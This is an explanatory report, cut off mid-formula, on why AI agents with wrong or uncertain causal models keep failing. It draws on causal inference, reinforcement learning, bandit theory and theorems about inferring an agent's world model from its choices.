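# How errors and uncertainty in an AI agent's causal model lead to failures that persist

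## What an agent's causal model is and how it can be wrong

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and receives feedback. Examples include a robot arm that stacks blocks and a language-model agent, which is a language model run in a loop where it acts, reads the results and acts again. To choose between actions, an agent needs some representation of what each would cause. That representation is its causal model, whether an engineer wrote it as equations or it is only implicit in how the agent behaves.

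Experience often corrects an agent's false causal model, because the agent gets a result it did not predict. But sometimes the agent keeps making the same mistake even though it continues to act and receive feedback. This report calls that a "persistent failure". Researchers study how it happens in causal inference (the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect), reinforcement learning (the part of machine learning in which agents learn from reward by trial and error), economics and psychology.

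Suppose an agent looks after a web server. It restarts the server at every outage, and nine times in ten the service is back within ten minutes. But the outages come from a fault in a network elsewhere that clears by itself, so they end within ten minutes with probability 0.9 whether or not anyone restarts the server. The agent has never seen an outage without a restart, so each recovery looks like a successful restart. The restarts also cut off requests the server was still handling, and they don't make recovery within ten minutes any more likely.

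### Variables, mechanisms and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and the mechanisms that fix their values. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, use the standard formalism, which goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Some variables take their values from outside the model, and each of the others has an equation that computes its value from other variables. For the server, the outside variables are whether an outage occurs and whether the network fault clears within ten minutes. The true equations are *restart* = *outage*, because the agent's policy (its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed) is to restart the server when there is an outage, and *recovery* = *fault clears*. The agent's model has a different second equation, in which *recovery* depends on *restart*.

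An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside. Formally, it replaces X's equation with the constant x and leaves all the other equations alone. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if something sets X to x in every case.

Observational and interventional probabilities can differ enough to reverse a decision. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a clinic with two treatments, A and B, where age affects both the prescription and the chance of recovery. Physicians give A to the oldest fifth of patients and B to everyone else. For one value of the example's free parameter, A would cure the youngest 40% of patients and B only the youngest 20%, so the probability of recovery under intervention is 0.4 for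 A and 0.2 for B. In the clinic's records, though, nobody who took A recovered, because they were all old, while a quarter of those who took B did. An agent that learned from these records without seeing the patients' ages would prefer B. Age is then a confounder, an unobserved common cause that can make two variables move together even if neither causes the other.

### The transition model of reinforcement learning

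In reinforcement learning, a model of an action's consequences is called a transition model. It gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and the action. When an agent sees only part of the state, the model uses observations instead. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines such a model as one that predicts the next observation from the interaction history and the current action. Both kinds are commonly called world models.

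A transition model gives P(next state | state, action), and whether this conditional probability is also the effect of the action depends on where the data came from. Including the action is not enough to make the model causal. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with a toy example of a store. A manager looks at the stock each day and decides whether to order, and unrecorded operating errors affect both the order and the next day's stock. In the records, an empty store with no order is full the next day with probability 0.1. If a program sets the order to "none" whenever the store is empty, the probability is 0.82. The probabilities differ because the manager skipped the order only on days without an error, while the program skips it whether or not there is an error. Both numbers belong to well-formed transition models, and the form of the data doesn't show which kind an agent has learned.

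When may an agent treat the one as the other? Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, a paper on robotic manipulation, prove that the two agree under four conditions:

- The outcome on record for an action is the outcome that setting the action would have produced.
- Intervening on the action changes the action's equation and no other.
- Nothing outside the recorded history influences both the action and the next state.
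- The policy that generated the data takes each action in question with some positive probability in each situation.

An agent can satisfy the third condition even if it misses a great deal, as long as what it missed did not influence the choice of action. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes how systems built from several language-model modules can violate this condition when a hidden factor influences both a module's choice and what happens downstream.

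The server agent meets the third condition. Its only reason for restarting is that it sees an outage, so its estimate of 0.9 for recovery after a restart is correct as a causal claim. It fails the fourth condition because its policy always restarts the server during an outage, and as Yang and colleagues note, a deterministic policy supplies no evidence about the actions it never takes. Any estimate the agent has for recovery without a restart therefore did not come from its data. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) states the general requirement that reading a predictor as interventional takes "sufficient action support and a valid causal identification argument".

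### Overconfident, undecided, or unable to represent the truth

Suppose "restarts help" means that 90% of outages end within ten minutes with a restart, but only 20% would without one. Under the rival hypothesis, which is true, both figures are 90%. If the agent restarts the service during an outage, a recovery within ten minutes has probability 0.9 under both hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, each such recovery multiplies the odds between them by 0.9/0.9, which is 1, so the odds stay the same even after a thousand recoveries.

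Each recovery seems to confirm that restarts help, probably because the agent compares that explanation with the wrong alternative. If the only alternative it considers is that 20% of outages end in time whatever it does, each recovery multiplies the odds that restarts help by 4.5, and four recoveries in a row raise its confidence from 50% to 99.8%. The recoveries are good evidence that more than 20% of outages end in time, but the agent credits them to the restart because it didn't consider the true explanation, that outages often end in time on their own.

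Three versions of the agent behave identically at the server but have different flaws. One is 99% sure that restarts help, perhaps because a manual recommends them. Another gives the two hypotheses equal probability and never runs the test that would decide between them. The third can consider only models in which an outage ends in time if a restart works and continues otherwise, so it can learn only how often restarts work. Suppose someone then blocks restarts for four outages, and all four end within ten minutes.

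| Agent | Belief that restarts help, at the start | After 1,000 outages, all with restarts | After four more without restarts, all ending in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 99% | 99% | 19% |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 0.2% |
| No model of unaided recovery | 100% | 100% | no update possible: every candidate model gave this result probability zero |

The first agent is miscalibrated. An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its beliefs are true, so about 90% of the claims it holds with 90% confidence should be true. Checking this takes many claims, because even a calibrated agent is wrong about one in a hundred of the things it is 99% sure of. Suppose the agent manages 200 services and is 99% sure, for each one, that restarts shorten outages. If it is calibrated, about 198 of those beliefs are true. Engineers then choose at random whether to restart at each outage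 and find that restarts help on only 140 services, or 70%, so the agent is overconfident by 29 percentage points. Its forecasts can still be accurate. It predicts recovery after a restart with probability 0.9, and about 900 of 1,000 restarts end in recovery. Someone who checked only the forecasts it makes in its normal work would conclude that it is perfectly calibrated.

The undecided agent has residual uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the causal model that remains after the data gathered so far. This differs from chance in the world, which remains even when the model is correct. For example, one outage in ten lasts longer than ten minutes, and an agent with the correct model still cannot predict which. Halpern and colleagues make the same distinction in their framework, where the true model stays fixed and the outside variables are drawn again each period. Repeated observation can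 reduce uncertainty about the model if the observations are relevant to it. The undecided agent's confidence fits its evidence, but it makes the mistake of not leaving a few outages alone, which would resolve its uncertainty.

None of the third agent's candidate models matches the truth, so the set is misspecified. More data of the usual kind only improves the agent's estimate of how often restarts work, which makes the model look better. Even from the decisive experiment, the agent would not learn what to believe instead. It needs a larger set of candidates, or a rule for what to do when every candidate has failed. The conditions can also overlap. The agent that compared restarts only with stubborn outages had left the truth out of its candidates, and to an observer it would simply look overconfident.

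### Where the loop from belief to data breaks

An agent chooses actions based on its beliefs, its actions determine which data it receives, and it uses those data to update its beliefs. Correcting a wrong belief depends on every step in this loop, so correction can fail at more than one point.

In the server example, the agent never produces the data that would test its belief. Halpern and colleagues describe the same problem in a fable about a tribe that prays before every sunrise, convinced that the sun would not rise otherwise. Since the tribe never skips a day, every sunrise fits its belief. In the formal version, the belief and the action form a steady state, in which the best action given the belief produces no evidence that would change the belief. The tribe is certain, so it also sees no value in an experiment. An agent that is 99% sure has nearly the same reason not to experiment,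 because it expects that leaving an outage alone would give up a likely recovery for a small chance of learning something. Learning algorithms that stop exploring can end up in the same position.

Other false beliefs lead an agent to actions that expose them. The companion example of Halpern and colleagues is the story of the cobra bounty in colonial India. The Governor, who wants fewer snakes, pays for dead cobras; people breed them for the money, some escape, and the number of snakes rises. His model left out breeding, but the bounty it led him to offer was the one action that would expose the omission, and once he saw the result he could withdraw it. His error came to light, unlike the tribe's, even though only he had omitted a variable. How badly a model misdescribes the world is therefore a poor guide to how long the error will last.

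People caught in the server agent's situation behave much as it does. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review two decades of their group's experiments, in which participants typically see a series of fictitious patients, some with a drug and some without, and judge whether the drug works. The standard measure of the relationship is

Δp = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d),

where a and b count the treated patients who did and did not recover, and c and d the untreated ones. For the server after 1,000 outages, a is 900, b is 100, and c and d are both zero, so the second term is 0/0 and Δp has no value. In one of the experiments, participants decided for themselves whom to treat with a useless drug. Those whose patients suffered no side effects gave it more often, and they came away more convinced that it worked. Other studies told participants to find out whether they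 had any control, and to do so by acting on about half of the trials. Those participants mostly judged correctly that they had none.

Missing data cannot be the whole explanation, because most of these people did see some untreated patients recover. Matute and colleagues report that people give extra weight to cases where treatment and recovery coincide. Here the loop breaks at a later step, where the relevant data are available but go unused. The server agent would make the same error if its logs included forty outages from a week when it was offline, thirty-six of which ended in time, and it never took them into account. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found something similar in language models in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* They wrote 1,000 medical scenarios, each a list of 20 to 100 cases in which recovery was equally likely with and without the treatment,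 and asked the models to rate the treatment's effectiveness, with 0 meaning none. Each list contained all the data needed for a correct answer, which took only counting and one subtraction. The median ratings were about 76 for GPT-4o-Mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Carro and colleagues also allow that the models may simply avoid the ends of a rating scale, which would push every answer above zero.

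An agent may also notice a result that conflicts with its causal model and explain it away. Suppose an outage ends a few seconds before the restart command runs, and the agent records the outage as a false alarm from the monitoring software. The agent might be right. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects this difficulty to the Duhem-Quine thesis in the philosophy of science: a prediction rests on many assumptions, so its failure does not show which of them is false. Its remedy is to require that a revision improve predictions on new tests. If the alarm was false, for instance, the server should have kept answering requests throughout, and the agent could check whether it did. If the agent gives the same explanation each time without checking, no evidence can correct its belief.

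Finally, an unexpected result can change an agent's next action without changing its causal model. Suppose an agent restarts a service during an outage, the restart fails, and the agent then waits and the service recovers. At the next outage it tries a restart again, because what it learned was only in its working notes for the first incident. Chu and colleagues distinguish re-planning, where an agent looks for a different action under the same model, from revising the model. They count a change as a revision only if it persists in a form the agent will use again. Re-planning can look like learning to an observer, because the agent did respond to what happened.

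### When the causal model is not at fault

An agent can fail repeatedly even when its causal model is correct. Chu and colleagues exclude the policy and the reward from their definition of a world model, so the planner that uses the model can be at fault when the model is not. An agent might correctly predict that 90% of outages will end without a restart, but restart the server anyway because its planner considers only actions that change something, or because it is rewarded for intervening. Or it might decide to wait, but an old script restarts the server automatically. Data from outages that were left alone would not fix any of these failures, because the agent's prediction is already correct. A bad outcome also doesn't prove that something is wrong with the agent, since one with a correct model and a sensible plan will still wait during the 10% of outages that don't end on their own.

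The log of restarts and recoveries would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires finding out what the agent predicts under do(restart = no). A prediction near 0.2 suggests that the fault is in the causal model, and one near 0.9 suggests that it is in the planner, the reward or the execution.

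## What reliable behaviour reveals about an agent's causal model

An engineer can infer what the server agent predicts under do(restart = no) from the agent's choices. This is useful because many agents can't answer questions, and an agent's answer may not match whatever guides its actions. If the agent chooses well under many different conditions, the engineer can also learn about the world from its choices, because the agent could hardly keep choosing well with a badly wrong causal model.

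### Reading a belief from a choice

Suppose the engineer gives the agent two options at each outage. Option B, calling a technician, pays 0.6 for certain. Option A, waiting, pays 1 if the network fault clears within ten minutes (Y = 1) and nothing otherwise. With probability q the engineer forces the fault to clear, and the agent knows q. Otherwise the fault clears with its natural probability p, which the engineer wants to learn. The expected payoff of waiting is

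q + (1 − q)p.

The engineer starts with q at zero and raises it in small steps. At first the agent calls the technician, and at q = 0.2 it switches to waiting. If the agent always picks the option with the higher expected payoff, the two expected payoffs must be equal at the switch. So 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.6, which gives p = (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5.

The value 0.5 is the agent's estimate of p, and it is also the true value if the agent's choices are the best ones. Real agents make mistakes, usually measured by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy available. Suppose the true p is 0.5 and the agent tolerates a regret of 0.04. Waiting earns 0.5q − 0.1 more reward than calling the technician, and this difference is within 0.04 of zero when q is between 0.12 and 0.28. The agent may switch anywhere in that range, so the engineer may infer any p from about 0.44 to 0.55.

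The server agent believes that only 20% of outages end without a restart, so it would switch at q = 0.5. The true figure is 90%. It would lose 0.3 per outage by calling the technician at q = 0, and almost 0.35 just before the switch. An agent whose regret stays below 0.04 at every q cannot be acting on that belief.

All this assumes the engineer knows what the agent wants. A switch at q = 0.2 also fits an agent that believes p is 0.25 and values the technician's visit at only 0.4. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) therefore separates an agent's beliefs from its preferences and from the mechanism that turns both into an action. Its experiments on a language-model agent in a grid world estimate beliefs from the model's internal activations and explicit reports, and use behaviour to estimate only the preferences.

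### The theorem of Richens and Everitt

A 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby shows that some optimal regulator of a system is a deterministic function of the system's state. People often cite it for the stronger claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, but the function could prescribe the same action in every state. A regulator that faces only one set of conditions may need no model. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that a thermostat keeps steering a room towards its set temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. If someone swapped the wires to the heater and the cooler, it would heat a room that was already too hot.

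Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it keeps succeeding after such changes. Their agent sees some variables of its environment, makes one decision and receives a payoff. The environment then undergoes a distribution shift, meaning that the agent acts in different conditions from those it trained in. They model these shifts as local interventions, such as setting a variable to a constant or adding a fixed amount to it, and as random mixtures of these interventions, like the engineer's forcing of Y with probability q. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot practise under it. A doctor is in this position after moving to a ward where all the patients have received a certain drug.

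Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks of this kind, the policies of an agent that is optimal under every such shift determine the true causal model. This includes the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff, even those the agent never sees. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate model. As δ goes to zero, the errors in the model's probabilities shrink to zero in proportion to δ. The approximate graph may omit weak causal links but contains no false ones. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret under these shifts.

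The result rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not influence the environmental variables that determine its payoff. Classifying an image meets this condition, and steering a robot usually doesn't.
- No single policy is best under every possible distribution of the variables.
- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the payoff function and the set of variables.
- The agent keeps its regret low under all mixtures of local interventions, including ones that hide some of its inputs.

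"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases. For instance, a variable might affect how widely payoffs vary but never their average, so an agent that maximises its average payoff has no reason to respond to it.

The proof uses the switching point again. An experimenter picks a variable that directly affects the payoff, forces all the others to fixed values, and finds the mixture at which the agent changes its choice. Since the payoff function is known, this gives an equation with one unknown, the variable's probability under those forced values. The experimenter then changes one of the forced values and repeats the procedure. If the probability changes, the variable whose value was changed is a direct cause of the one under study. The experimenter then applies the same method to each direct cause, working backwards until the graph is complete.

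Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, X and Y. They simulated the agents with a program that computed the better of two options in each case, but chose at random whenever the worse one was within the regret bound. An algorithm then tried to infer from these choices whether X caused Y or Y caused X. With a regret bound equal to 30% of the difference in expected payoff between the options, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the method works even with fairly careless agents, at least in very small environments. But because the agents were simulated rather than trained, the experiment is no evidence that any trained agent meets the theorem's conditions.

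Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending the result to sequences of decisions that influence the environment. The paper itself also drops the assumption that the agent knows which task or shift it faces. Such an agent must rely on its own history alone, so whatever it has learned about the world must be in its memory.

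The theorem also implies that if an agent's training data do not determine the causal model, no learning method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a classifier that predicts a label Y from features X, where the label causes the features. Even unlimited samples of X and Y would usually fit the opposite causal direction equally well, but the classifier needs the right direction to cope with shifts in both X and Y. The server agent has even worse data, because its records contain no outage without a restart.

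### What training never tested

Few agents face every possible shift in training. Suppose that while the agent was learning to choose between waiting and calling a technician, the engineer forced every fault to clear, so that q was always 1. An agent that believes p is 0.2 and one that knows it is 0.9 would both wait every time, predict every outcome correctly and have zero regret. When the engineer stops intervening, the agent with the false belief calls the technician at every outage and earns 0.6, although waiting would earn 0.9 on average. If the technician ends each outage at once, the agent never sees one end on its own, so its false belief persists. Language-model agents can similarly win a level of an unfamiliar game with a wrong theory of its rules.

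In a more extreme example from *Dual-Frontier* (2026), the agent correctly predicts the result of every action it takes but earns no reward. It has three available actions. Action 0 never reaches the goal, action 1 reaches it with some probability, and action 2 always reaches it, but the planner compares only actions 0 and 1. The agent's world model predicts that all three fail, which is correct only for action 0. Since actions 0 and 1 look equally bad, the planner defaults to action 0, which fails as predicted.

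How much of the lost reward is due to the world model, and how much to the planner, depends on how often action 1 would succeed. If it would succeed 70% of the time, a correct world model would recover 70% of the lost reward, and the other 30% is due to the planner. If it would succeed 10% of the time, the proportions are very different. The agent never tries action 1, so its records are identical in both cases, however many episodes it completes. Inspecting the world model's parameters doesn't help either, because the success rate is a fact about the environment, and someone has to try action 1 to learn it.

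### How far past behaviour predicts future behaviour

Observers may be unable to predict an agent's behaviour even if it has tried every action. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that knows the exact effect of each of its actions in the training environment and maximises its expected payoff. Their example is a medical AI choosing between two treatments. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which takes one of two values. In training, 40% of patients recover with treatment 0 and 60% with treatment 1, so the AI prefers treatment 1. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at the value that 40% of the training patients had naturally.

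Bellot and colleagues build two causal models that agree on all the training data, including how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery occurs under each treatment. But with the second drug, the models imply opposite choices of treatment.

| Condition | Recovery with treatment 0 | Recovery with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| Second drug, under model 1 | 20% | 80% |
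| Second drug, under model 2 | 80% | 40% |

The models can disagree because 60% of the training patients had the other blood pressure, and the data don't show how those patients would do if a drug changed it. An observer can still work out how large the disagreement could be. The patients who already had the relevant blood pressure and recovered make up 40% of everyone under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 0. In the worst case for treatment 1, none of the remaining 60% would recover with it and all of them would with treatment 0, so 40% would recover with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0. In the best case, 100% would recover with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. The AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage could therefore lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment.

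In this example, the width of the interval is twice the share of patients whose blood pressure the drug would change. Past behaviour is therefore a better guide when the new condition was already common in training. Experiments in several environments can also narrow the interval. It widens if the AI's beliefs about its training environment are only approximately right. With errors of up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard distance between probability distributions, the interval runs from −0.55 to 0.88. If the AI learns that some mechanism has changed, but neither it nor the observer knows how, past behaviour does not rule out any decision.

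These limits are compatible with the theorem of Richens and Everitt, who reconstruct the causal model from choices under every shift. Bellot and colleagues usually have choices from only one or a few environments, which is the more realistic case for someone who deploys an agent. In that case, the agent may hold the wrong one of the two models because nothing in its experience could have distinguished them.

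### New goals instead of new environments

Many current agents receive a wide range of goals in roughly the same environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for them. Their environment has finitely many states, the agent sees its state in full, and the transition probabilities never change. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Its policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

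√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method again relies on the agent's choices. The agent gets a goal that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways, and its first action indicates which way it is more likely to succeed.

Suppose δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle sequences of 51 sub-goals. For a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most about 0.11, and with 201 sub-goals the bound falls to about 0.05. For a transition with probability 0.01, however, the bound at 51 sub-goals is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent could meet the standard while treating a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals puts no useful limit on what the transition probabilities could be.

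They also tested a weaker condition in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee above did not apply. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals, but this average can hide a large error in one place. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the positive result to agents that see only part of the state, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends it by deriving a predictive internal state from low average regret on prediction tasks.

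A transition model covers the effects of the agent's own actions, but it needn't include the causal relations between variables at the same moment. Suppose the server agent records processor temperature and response time every minute. Heat may slow the responses, or a backlog of slow responses may heat the processor. If both explanations give the same transition probabilities, the agent can plan for any goal without knowing which is true. But it needs to know which is true if a technician cools the room, because cooling will speed up the responses only if heat was slowing them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals.

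Another of their results may be more useful for diagnosing a failing agent. The theorem's procedure recovers the true dynamics of the environment because the agent is assumed to succeed in that environment. If the agent is instead nearly optimal according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes.

### Accurate orbits and a wrong law of force

A network can also predict extremely well without learning the model a scientist would use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for solar systems outside the training data had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Newton's laws determine each planet's next position from the state of the system, which consists of the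 planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned to represent that state.

Their inductive-bias probe tests how a network generalises from a little new data. They fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on a small artificial dataset in which the output depends only on the state, check its predictions for other inputs, and repeat this with many such datasets. A network that relies on the state should give the same prediction for two inputs in the same state, and usually different predictions for inputs in different states. For simple cases, they score each property separately, from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one.

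The board game Othello is one of those cases, with the position on the board as the state. After training on game records, the transformer's top predicted move was legal about 90% of the time. Yet it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had improved neither score. The probe can give high scores on other tasks. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on a task about movement along a line of five positions. In Othello, the networks tended to merge different boards that allow the same legal moves, and predicting a legal move doesn't require telling those boards apart.

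For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues used 100 artificial datasets and compared the network with a model that had direct access to the state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force between planet and sun, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. Three of the five didn't include distance. The same search found Newton's law in the predictions of the model with access to the state.

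The orbit network only had to predict positions in ordinary orbits, which Kepler could do from their elliptical shape without a law of force. Nobody doubled a planet's mass halfway through a sequence, so the network was never penalised for mishandling such a change. Its success is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that competence requires a causal model. The theorem of Richens and Everitt applies only to an agent that also copes with interventions, and it suggests that a network without the right causal model will fail under some of them.

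A poor score on the probe is also somewhat ambiguous. The network may lack the information, or fine-tuning may fail to use information the network has. Earlier researchers found a representation of the Othello board inside a network trained on the game, and when they changed that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. Vafa and colleagues reply that a network's activations can encode several descriptions of the state, so finding one doesn't establish which the network will rely on in a new task. Their evidence is strongest as a warning about transfer to new tasks.

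A reply from 2026, *From Kepler to Newton*, traces the failure to how the network received and processed its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained the network to choose the right bin, as a language model chooses the next word. This scheme did not encode which bins were close together in space, and the network's internal representations did not form a good map. The reply adds general assumptions about smoothness and stability in space, and limits how many past positions the network receives. When the network receives only the last two positions, which are enough to estimate the current velocity, it learns a Newtonian model based on forces. With a long history, it learns a Keplerian model based on the shape of the orbit. Both models fit ordinary orbits, so which one a network learns can depend on a design choice as small as the length of its input.

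## A learner that stops experimenting too soon

An agent can settle on the wrong action even if it includes the true model among those it considers, applies Bayes' rule correctly and knows that it is unsure. A simple example is a machine with two levers, S for safe and U for uncertain. Lever S pays 0.5 every time, and the agent knows this. Lever U pays 1 with a fixed probability of 0.7 and otherwise nothing, so it is the better lever. The agent doesn't know this probability and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In each round it pulls the lever with the higher expected payoff, and it pulls U if they are equal.

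Researchers call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine, and call each option an arm. The agent sees only the payoff of the arm it pulls. It may therefore need to explore, that is, to choose an action for the information it provides rather than for its expected reward, but the agent here never does.

### How the agent gives up on the better lever

After s successes and f failures with lever U, the agent's expected payoff from U is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). This falls below 0.5 once failures outnumber successes, and the agent then switches to S. It gets no more data about U, so its estimate stays below 0.5 and it never tries U again.

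The number of successes minus the number of failures is a random walk. It starts at 0, goes up by one with probability 0.7 and down by one with probability 0.3, and the agent abandons U when it reaches −1. Let h be the probability that the walk ever falls one step below its current position. It can do so at once, with probability 0.3. Or it can go up first, with probability 0.7, and then it has to fall two steps, which has probability h². So

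h = 0.3 + 0.7h².

The solutions are 1 and 0.3/0.7. Since the walk rises by 0.4 per pull on average, it has some chance of never falling below its start, which rules out 1. The agent therefore abandons the better lever with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, and then loses 0.2 per round forever. In 70% of these cases, it abandons the lever after one pull.

After that one failure, the agent's expected payoff from U is 1/3, but it still thinks there is a 25% chance that U is better than S. That figure is well calibrated if someone set U's probability at random between 0 and 1. So unlike the overconfident server agent, the lever agent is only uncertain, but its own choices never reduce that uncertainty.

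The agent's own estimates favor experimenting. By those estimates, another pull of U lowers the expected payoff for that round by 0.5 − 1/3, or about 0.17, while knowing U's true probability would raise the expected payoff by about 0.04 in every later round. With 1,000 rounds to go, that knowledge would add about 42 in total. Fifty more pulls would provide most of it and sacrifice a payoff of about 8. The agent doesn't make this calculation because its rule is based only on the next payoff.

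### Patient agents can make the same mistake

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated each price a seller could charge as an arm of a bandit. He found that even a seller who takes the future into account and follows the best possible policy can settle on the wrong price if later profits count for less than present ones.

In the lever example, suppose each payoff counts for 1% less than one a round earlier, so that all future rounds together count for as much as 99 present ones. After four failures in a row, knowing U's true probability would be worth only 0.0026 a round, or 0.26 in total, while the next pull has an expected loss of 0.33. Even if that pull revealed the true probability, it wouldn't be worth making, so an optimal agent stops after four initial failures at the latest. The chance of four failures in a row is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If payoffs lose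 only 0.1% per round, the same calculation gives seven failures and a chance of 0.02%. A more patient agent is much less likely to make the permanent mistake, but any fixed discount leaves some chance of it.

### Acting on the current estimate

Companies and engineers often use a simpler method called certainty equivalence. They estimate the unknown quantity, act as if the estimate were exact, and repeat this when new data arrive. Keskin and Zeevi (2017) prove in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* that the estimates can converge to a wrong value, a failure they call incomplete learning.

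In 1982, Lai and Robbins showed that a controller that estimates how a system responds while trying to steer it to a target can converge to the wrong setting. Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, extended the proof to a seller who faces linear demand with random noise. With positive probability, the seller charges the highest permitted price from the third period on, although a lower price is best. Den Boer and Zwart acknowledge that a manager who noticed this would probably just raise the limit. But their simulations suggest that prices can also settle inside the permitted range, where nothing looks unusual, and that prices almost never settle at the best value.

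A seller can get stuck in this way even while data keep coming in. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi's *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2010) gives an example with two hypotheses about demand. Under the first, a customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p, and under the second, with probability 0.8 − 0.3p. Both probabilities are 0.5 at a price of 1, so neither a sale nor a refusal at that price changes the seller's belief. If the seller gives the second hypothesis probability 2/3, the weighted average of the two curves is 1 − 0.5p. Expected revenue is then highest at p = 1, so the seller charges that price for ever. The best price is 0.78 under the first hypothesis and 1.33 under the second, so the seller loses 8% of the achievable revenue if the first is true and 6% if the second is. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who maximises only the next expected profit can drift to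 this price from other starting beliefs. McLennan and a co-author prove that where this happens to a short-sighted learner, the trap also exists for a learner that values experiments but discounts the future heavily enough.

In game theory, the corresponding idea is self-confirming equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define it as a situation where each player's strategy is the best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in actual play. The beliefs may be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. An agent that has settled on lever S is in a one-player version of this. It is right about S, and it never makes the move that would correct its estimate of U. (A related concept, Berk-Nash equilibrium, covers agents whose candidate models all exclude the truth.)

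Certainty equivalence doesn't always fail, because circumstances sometimes force an agent to try other actions. If lever S were out of order one day in ten, the lever agent would pull U on those days and eventually learn its true value. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) reports both failure and success for a simulated online retailer that bids for advertising. When the retailer bids zero, it gets no clicks and stops learning how clicks depend on bids. But the best bid also varies with the remaining stock and time. In a setting where these changes repeatedly led the retailer to bid again, certainty equivalence did better than the methods that explore deliberately.

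### Priors that rule out exploration

The lever agent's uniform prior was reasonable. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad prior can mislead even an ideal reasoner indefinitely. The paper studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected reward. AIXI gives some probability to every computable environment, but this doesn't guarantee that it will gather the data needed to correct a bad prior.

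The proof constructs a prior for which this is false. It starts with any computable policy, such as "always pull S", and defines an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell". The dogmatic prior gives the hell environment probability 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number, and shares the rest among all the others. With ε = 0.1, the agent is 91% sure that pulling U would lead to hell. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects at most 0.09 on average from deviating and about 0.5 from pulling S, so it pulls S.

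Each payoff from S is just as likely in the hell environment as it is without the punishment, so the probability of hell stays at 91% however long the agent continues with S. The agent would deviate only if it expected almost no payoff from the prescribed policy, because then it would have little to lose. Like the tribe that prays before every sunrise, it never tests its belief, although it does give the truth a positive probability.

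### Optimism, Thompson sampling and forced exploration

One repair is optimism, which rates each lever by the highest value that the data still make plausible. A standard rule called UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound") rates a lever at

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n),

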